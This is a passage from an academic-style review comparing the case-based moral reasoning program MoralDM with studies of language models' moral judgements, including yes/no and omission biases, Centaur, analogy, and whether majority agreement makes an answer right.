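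Most of the models also favoured the answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. On everyday dilemmas based on Reddit posts, this bias towards "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models.

A language model with a much stronger omission bias than people have could match the majority in Ritov and Baron's twelve dilemmas as often as a program that always does nothing. Its high score would not show this difference in bias.

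The biases probably came from training models to be chatbots. In the last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The version without fine-tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on people's choices in psychology experiments.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports a much larger test of ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, with 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. A model that tends to say "no" might be avoiding the word "yes", choosing the second option, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. To separate these tendencies, Huang asked whether models approved or opposed an action, reversed the order of the options, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

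Every model showed at least one such bias. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.91 towards "no" when "no" came second. The word itself accounted for 0.70 of this and its position for 0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, seemed almost unbiased when the question changed from "approve" to "oppose". With neutral labels, however, it had a bias of 0.42 towards whichever option affirmed the question, which fell to 0.22 at higher reasoning effort.

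These biases can be reduced. Extended reasoning removed most of Sonnet 4.5's bias towards "no", and all the biases were small in Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning. Letting models state a decision in their own words, which a second model then classified, also worked well. Classifiers from two companies agreed 99.3 per cent of the time, and the resulting choices correlated at 0.87 with the models' ratings of the same options on numerical scales.

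Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements don't hold up.

A model's answer should sometimes change when the causal structure changes, and there is some evidence that Delphi's does. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by adding context to simple actions. Delphi's judgements always moved in the same direction as people's, and the size of the change also matched in 74.5 per cent of cases. But most of the additions were familiar details, such as whether a library is on fire, and accounting for these is easier than telling a side effect from a means.

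Studies using moral dilemmas have examined language models' reasons more than their choices. According to *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), more capable models reason more deontologically when two groups are the same size, and more about consequences when the sizes differ. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), however, classifies the explanations of 13 models by stage of moral reasoning and finds nearly identical profiles across six quite different dilemmas. These results are compatible because a model can mention group sizes when they differ and still argue at the same stage in every dilemma.

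Huang kept the stories fixed, so the large experiment can't show how the models respond to a different causal structure. Researchers could test this by writing new stories with the same causal structures as Waldmann and Dieterich's dilemmas. A model that matched people would give stable answers across different wordings, and its approval would fall by about as much as theirs when someone throws a guest instead of the bomb.

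### Centaur and the problem of explanation

Centaur is a more serious rival to cognitive models because its developers fitted it directly to human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, written out in ordinary language. They kept Llama's own weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

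The researchers then tested Centaur on people whose choices were not in its training data. Its average score corresponds to a typical probability of about 64 per cent for the choice a person made, compared with 57 per cent for specialised cognitive models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in several kinds of experiment missing from its training data, including one on moral decisions.

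This is a much better test than counting majorities, because it uses every participant's choice and the model was not trained on those participants. Centaur also receives a participant's earlier choices in the same session, which help it predict the next one, but there are no earlier choices to use for someone who answers a single dilemma.

Good prediction doesn't always extend to new tasks. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports testing Centaur on a card-sorting task that was not in its training data. In this task, people have to notice that the sorting rule has changed. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur performed the task itself, it made many more mistakes than people did, often by keeping to the old rule.

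Critics also object that Centaur doesn't explain the choices it predicts. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur offers no mechanisms of cognition and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) adds that Centaur performs the same task in every experiment, continuing a story about somebody in an experiment.

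*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives an example of why even a match with the full distribution of human behaviour doesn't identify the process behind it. In one well-known task, a person's first choice affects which second choice they get. Some people use this connection to plan ahead, while others repeat whatever earned a reward. Centaur reproduces the mixture of both strategies across people, but has no explicit mechanism for planning ahead.

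A model like Centaur can still help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues looked at an experiment in which people chose between two products with ratings from four experts. They gave the data to a language model, DeepSeek-R1, which generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. The researchers turned this hypothesis into a formula, which scored 181.7 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

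They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not, much as Agrawal and colleagues did with their neural network. In these cases, people followed a better expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. A formula that gave some weight to both strategies scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and researchers could see what it assumed. The same method could suggest missing rules for MoralDM, but researchers would need to test each new rule on people.

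### Do language models reason by analogy?

A language model might use analogy without having a component for it. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) examines models' internal representations as they compare stories and finds that information about shared structure becomes easier to separate in the middle layers. When a model compares two stories successfully, its representations of their words align more closely, even if the stories share few words. This resembles the alignment in Gentner's theory, though it doesn't show that models follow the same steps as SME.

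Tests of whether models choose the right analogy have mostly used everyday stories. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) cites a 2023 benchmark in which ChatGPT found the best match among four stories 44 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent for people. That result is too old to describe current models.

Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, built a system that combines a language model with a matching procedure similar to SME. The language model divides each story into events and describes them in more general terms. For example, "Johnny had too many projects" is described as "tasks workload", as a struggle and as the main event of the story. The system then looks for the best one-to-one match between the events of two stories.

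The researchers used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, the system had to choose which of two stories was analogous to an original story, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the percentage of correct choices when the analogous story looked quite different from the original.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, best result | 52% | 42% |
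| Matching without general descriptions | 24% | 20% |
| Matching with general descriptions, best result | 47% | 46% |

General descriptions made the matching far better, but still no better than guessing. On a different set of short stories with four options each, the combined system scored 46 and 45 per cent, compared with 41 and 28 per cent for the language models alone. The results support combining the two methods in small models, but they don't show how well a frontier model would do alone. Khojasteh and colleagues also found that their system handled unstated causes in a story poorly, which could be a serious problem for moral dilemmas.

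Finding an analogous story is also easier than drawing the right moral from it, as the two bomb dilemmas show. One test of moral analogy could give a model a solved dilemma and a new one, and vary their surface and structural similarity separately. Another could check whether a model shows the one-way effect that Wiegmann and Waldmann found between the Push and Switch dilemmas. The model would have to answer both in one conversation. In Huang's experiment every question started a new conversation, so an earlier dilemma could not influence a later answer.

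### Giving a language model precedents

Developers can also supply cases explicitly, or they can use analogical prompting, in which a model first produces its own relevant example and then solves the new problem. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites research in which analogical prompting improved results, particularly for larger models such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2. For a moral dilemma, the model would choose or invent the precedent itself, so the precedent might only support the answer the model would have given anyway.

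*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a project that would give AI systems a shared collection of cases, much as lawyers have precedents. The researchers started with a few cases and asked experts which features mattered. A language model then changed those features to produce more cases. The project's supporters argue that people can often agree about a particular case even when they can't agree on a general principle.

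This is close to MoralDM's case library, and it would help with confusable cases. If experts said it matters whether a harm is a means or a side effect, the language model could write both versions of the restaurant dilemma, and people could then judge each one.

A retrieved case is a precedent only if it affects the answer. Researchers could test this by reversing the verdict in the stored case, or replacing the case with an irrelevant one, and checking whether the new verdict changes. MoralDM passes this test by design when its rules return nothing, because its analogical module can then base a decision only on the retrieved cases.

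### What this leaves for the hybrid approach

Language models have removed some of the practical obstacles that MoralDM's builders faced. Experimenters no longer need to simplify the English or write out obvious consequences by hand to get an answer, and a model can respond to thousands of everyday situations. Translating dilemmas reliably into logic is still difficult, but only systems that apply formal rules or match structures explicitly need to do it.

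Some developers of language models have returned to combining rules with examples. Delphi could make mistakes that people rarely make, for instance when asked about committing genocide to create jobs. Jiang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid version that breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's judgement of each part, and adds judgements from ten moral rules, such as "do not kill". It then looks for the most consistent overall answer and marks the judgements that conflict with it, so people can see which ones it rejected. MoralDM instead settles a conflict by giving one module priority. The hybrid was 3.7 per cent more accurate than Delphi on deliberately difficult questions and 2.0 per cent less accurate on ordinary ones.

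An explicit precedent is useful because researchers can test whether it affected a decision. When MoralDM copies a decision from the factory dilemma, they can remove that case and run the program again. A language model can cite the factory dilemma as its reason, but that explanation may not describe what produced the answer.

Centaur and MoralDM are harder to compare on the aim of having known parameters. Researchers can download Centaur's weights, but no single weight corresponds to omission bias or sensitivity to numbers. MoralDM's parameter k is supposed to have such a meaning, but the published formulas for it don't work. A simple model with a few estimated weights, like the one Binz and colleagues developed with Centaur's help, currently meets this aim better than either program. Companies update or withdraw the language models they host, so another laboratory may be unable to repeat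 a test on the same system.

MoralDM at least makes claims about how people judge that an experiment could disprove, for instance by showing that teaching people the Pourya Vali story does not change their later choices. A language model could correctly predict the result of that experiment whether or not people use precedents, because its developers built it to predict text or choices without assuming anything about how people make moral judgements.

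## Does agreement with people make a model's answers right?

The work on MoralDM uses both "normative" and "correct" for the right answer to a dilemma, and in the convoy case the two words refer to opposite choices. In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach*, Dehghani and colleagues describe "a conflict between normative outcomes and intuitive judgments", where the normative outcome is to divert the trucks. But when they score the program, they count the participants' choice, leaving the convoy alone, as "correct". They add that the more similar two dilemmas are in structure, the more likely the choice suggested by the precedent is to be "the correct moral one". Dehghani describes the program's output as the decision "morally preferred for a given culture". He also wants machines to distinguish between "pure utilitarian and moral decisions", which seems to imply that a utilitarian decision can't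 be a moral one.

The claim about similar dilemmas could be descriptive, meaning that the program matches the majority more often when it uses a closer precedent. Researchers could check this by comparing match rates at different similarity scores. The claim could instead be normative, meaning that closer precedents make the program more likely to do what is right. A survey can't establish this without an argument that the participants chose rightly.

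### From a majority to a right answer

Such an argument would need these premises:

1. Most participants made a certain choice.
2. Their choice expresses what their community judges to be right.
3. What the community judges to be right is right, or probably right.
4. A machine should do what is right.

For the convoy, it is less certain than the MoralDM papers suggest that most participants made the choice. What people choose may also differ from what they judge to be right. Ritov and Baron asked participants what they would do, and someone could believe that diverting the trucks is right but still be unable to give an order that kills 100 people. The participants also may not represent their community, and other communities may choose differently, as many Iranians did.

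A community may not even have a consistent judgement. Suppose three people consider the traffic and convoy dilemmas:

| | Are the two dilemmas morally alike? | Leave the traffic money where it is? | Leave the convoy alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | yes | yes | yes |
| Person B | yes | no | no |
| Person C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent. A program that accepted the majority's first two answers would conclude by analogy that it should leave the convoy alone, which is a mistake by the majority criterion. In *Consistency, common morality, and reflective equilibrium*, Brand Ballard (2003) argues that if common morality really is inconsistent, ethicists may have to be more open to revising it. If people's answers contradict one another, a model that reproduces them all must get at least one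 wrong.

If being right simply meant being accepted by one's community, the premise that the community is right would be true by definition, but anyone who opposed slavery in a society that accepted it would have been wrong until opinion changed. Blass and Forbus instead call solutions to moral dilemmas "inherently subjective". But if the right answer varies from person to person, the majority's choice could be wrong for everyone in the minority.

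A more modest defence is that the majority's judgement is evidence of the right answer. In slides on learning morality from people, Conitzer (2017) notes that this method will at best reach the current human level of moral decision-making. It might still do better than any individual, because voting can remove individual errors. For example, if 101 people each have an independent 60 per cent chance of judging a dilemma correctly, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But voting magnifies errors that people share. If a common bias lowers each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time. MoralDM's designers set out to reproduce shared tendencies, and the size of the majority doesn't show whether those tendencies are errors.

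### Whose norms should a machine follow?

Another reason Blass and Forbus want machines to reason about morality as people do is trust. They argue that we will trust a machine to make the right decision in high-stakes situations, such as driving on a highway, only if it learns and reasons as we do. This might be true, but people could also trust a machine because it shares their mistakes.

In the supplement to their article, Blass and Forbus imagine a self-driving car approaching a one-lane bridge when a child runs out after a ball. The car can't stop in time and must either hit the child or go off a cliff and kill its passenger. They argue that two "perfectly sane, healthy, moral people" might want different things here, and that each person's car should act accordingly, with the decision left to the passengers rather than the engineers.

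This standard conflicts with the majority criterion. If 70 of 100 owners would choose the cliff, the other 30 cars would be wrong by that criterion to follow their owners' norms. The argument is also about who has the authority to decide, and a passenger with that authority could still decide badly.

Blass and Forbus make an exception for criminals and psychopaths, who they say should not be able to use their machines to "advance their own agendas at the expense of others". This restriction is sensible but requires a moral standard that doesn't come from the owner. A passenger who would rather hit the child than die also puts their own interests first, yet Blass and Forbus accept this as a choice a moral person might make. They need a principle that distinguishes this passenger from the criminal, and a machine can't get one by learning its owner's norms.

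### Is the preference for inaction a mistake?

Jonathan Baron, who ran the convoy study with Ritov, thinks that omission bias is often an error. In *Nonconsequentialist decisions* (1994), he argues that the best decisions are those with the best expected consequences for people's goals. He uses this as a normative standard and separates it from prescriptive rules, which are the best rules for people to follow given their limitations.

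Baron's argument is a version of the Golden Rule. Suppose a girl has a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from a disease. A vaccine would prevent the disease but has a 5 in 10,000 chance of killing her. Like anyone in her position, she has good reason to want other people to follow a norm that gets her vaccinated. A norm that forbids causing her death but permits letting her die would double her risk. Baron adds that intuitions about acts and omissions can't count against this argument, because they are what is in dispute.

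He explains the bias as an overgeneralised rule. Harmful acts are usually more intentional than harmful omissions, so it usually makes sense to condemn them more, but people do so even when the intention is the same. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) tested this with stories such as one about John, who wants to beat the tennis player Ivan Lendl and knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In the other, Lendl orders the dressing before John can recommend it, and John keeps quiet. Ten of 33 participants thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and none thought the reverse. Most participants apparently saw no difference, so by the majority criterion a model with no omission bias would be right about this story.

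Baron also reports that presenting the Golden Rule argument largely eliminated the bias. This suggests many people had followed a habit they weren't committed to, although people can also be persuaded by bad arguments.

The argument is weaker for the convoy because the 100 people in the first camp would die so that others could live, whereas the girl faces both risks herself. As in the contractualist models, the result depends on whether the refugees choose before they know which camp they are in, and requiring them to do so is itself a moral assumption. A critic could also deny that goals are the only reasons to endorse norms, since a person's right not to be killed might be another.

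Even if Baron is right, a rule against causing deaths could be a good prescriptive rule for people who miscalculate or favour themselves. Whether it is also a good rule for a program depends on the program's weaknesses, such as errors in the information it receives.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues more broadly that people use moral rules of thumb that work well in ordinary life but fail in unusual situations. In *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics* (2005), he maintains that we can identify such errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. That may be possible for some errors, but it is difficult for the convoy. Nearly everyone agrees that saving more lives counts for something. To call the refusal an error, we must also hold that the extra 900 lives outweigh any objection to causing 100 deaths, which is the point in dispute.

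Ritov, in *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules*, distinguishes mental shortcuts from moral rules that people deliberately maintain, even if those rules began as automatic emotional reactions. One participant might refuse to divert the convoy out of habit, and another after careful thought. MoralDM gives the same answer for both, so its agreement with them doesn't show whether it has reproduced a mistake or a considered moral judgement.

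### When the distinctions are real

Allman and Woodward (2008), in *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, describe two extreme positions on moral intuitions. Some philosophers, such as Peter Singer, regard them as unjustified biases, while others, such as Frances Kamm, treat agreement with them as almost a requirement for an acceptable moral theory.

Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley case in 1967, distinguished the duty not to injure people from the usually weaker duty to help them. Judith Jarvis Thomson later argued that someone may redirect an existing threat from many people to fewer, as long as the means don't violate anyone's rights. Her argument supports the usual answers to both bomb dilemmas, since throwing the bomb onto the patio redirects the threat, while throwing a guest onto the bomb violates the guest's rights. Kamm also defends limits on harming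 people and, according to a review of *Intricate Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, bases them on the potential victim rather than on the person acting. If any of these philosophers is right, some departures from counting lives reflect real moral differences.

However, their distinctions don't always support the majority. Foot thought that a doctor with a scarce drug should save five patients who each need a fifth of it, rather than one who needs all of it. The convoy dilemma looks similar, because the food hasn't arrived and the choice is whom to help. On this reading, a follower of Foot could agree with Baron that the trucks should go to the larger camp. Someone might reply that the first camp already has a claim to the food. MoralDM's encoding of the convoy dilemma leaves out the details needed to represent this disagreement.

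A good psychological explanation can count against a judgement. In *Lecture 06*, Butterfill quotes Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell's argument that research may show that what causes us to respond differently to similar cases doesn't justify those responses. Waldmann and Dieterich's theory may be an example. If people refuse to throw a guest onto the bomb because they pay too little attention to the other nine, a model that accurately reproduces this process would give us a reason to doubt the refusal. This conclusion also needs the moral premise that a lapse of attention doesn't justify treating the nine as less important.

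### Reasoning from cases as ethics

Some philosophers defend reasoning from cases as a way to find right answers, which would give MoralDM's method some normative support. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived casuistry in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). A casuist starts from paradigm cases with clear answers and works outwards to harder ones, asking how each differs from the paradigm and whether the difference matters. Both men had worked with an American commission on research ethics, whose members often agreed about particular cases while disagreeing about principles.

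A casuist chooses a paradigm case because its answer is secure. MoralDM's case library has no such requirement, so a disputed dilemma like the convoy can become a precedent for other cases. Even careful judgements about cases can be unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* cites evidence that the order in which professional philosophers read cases affects their judgements.

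In *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, Paulo (2019) complains that most supporters of case-based reasoning don't explain clearly how they resolve inconsistencies or derive principles from cases. He builds his method on Campbell and Kumar's account of consistency reasoning, in which a person who has judged two similar cases differently must either find a morally relevant difference or change one of the judgements. In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May argue that such reasoning can help change attitudes on issues such as gay rights and eating meat.

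MoralDM carries out only part of this process. It applies old decisions to new dilemmas but never reconsiders an old decision in light of a new dilemma. A person who felt sure the convoy should go to the larger camp might decide they had been wrong about the traffic money. Even when Blass and Forbus's version rejects a precedent, it leaves the precedent's decision unchanged in the library.

Critics of casuistry object that any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so an analogy needs an explanation of which similarities matter before it can be used. SME doesn't provide one because it has no measure of moral importance. If the 100 people in the first camp asked you to send their food to the larger camp, their request could settle the dilemma. But if the drivers asked for a lunch break, and an experimenter encoded both requests in the same form, each would affect the similarity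 score equally.

Dehghani and colleagues could reply that structural similarity is still a useful guide, because moral judgements often depend on causes and the program aligns dilemmas by their causal structure. This is reasonable, but it relies on a view about which causal relations matter, and the similarity score can't be used to choose between such views. A utilitarian would care mainly about how many people are helped or harmed, while a follower of Foot would care whether the action injures people or only fails to help them.

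### How a mistake becomes a precedent

In one test, Dehghani and colleagues stored only decisions that matched the participants' choices. This method could still store moral errors. If the majority was wrong about the convoy, it would have stored the wrong answer and excluded the right one. Outside an experiment, there may be no survey to check a decision against.

The program can also count a stored error more than once. Suppose the library contains one relevant case, in which the program wrongly chose to act, and the rules can't solve the next dilemma. The program copies the earlier decision and stores the result as a second case. Someone then adds a third relevant case with the correct decision, which is to do nothing. If all three are acceptable precedents for another dilemma, the program will choose to act by two votes to one, although one of the two votes for acting was copied from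 the other.

Stored errors could do more damage in the 2009 and 2015 versions, which give precedents more power than the original program did. Merging cases may help with isolated mistakes. If one wrong decision merges with four right ones, its share is only 0.2, and the program might ignore it. Merging wouldn't help if the program had already copied the mistake into most of the cases.

Each solved case in Blass and Forbus's experiment has separate statements for the right choice (`rightChoice`) and for what the person decided (`makeDecision`). The two always agree there, because Blass and Forbus based both on the majority's answer. But the program takes its answer from `makeDecision`, so if someone stored a cautionary tale about a bad decision, the program could copy that decision even though the case listed a different choice as right.

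The published versions of MoralDM have no procedure for overruling a stored case the way a court can overrule its own precedents. A person could inspect the stored reasons and trace a bad decision to the case it came from, but deleting that case would leave copies of it in the library.
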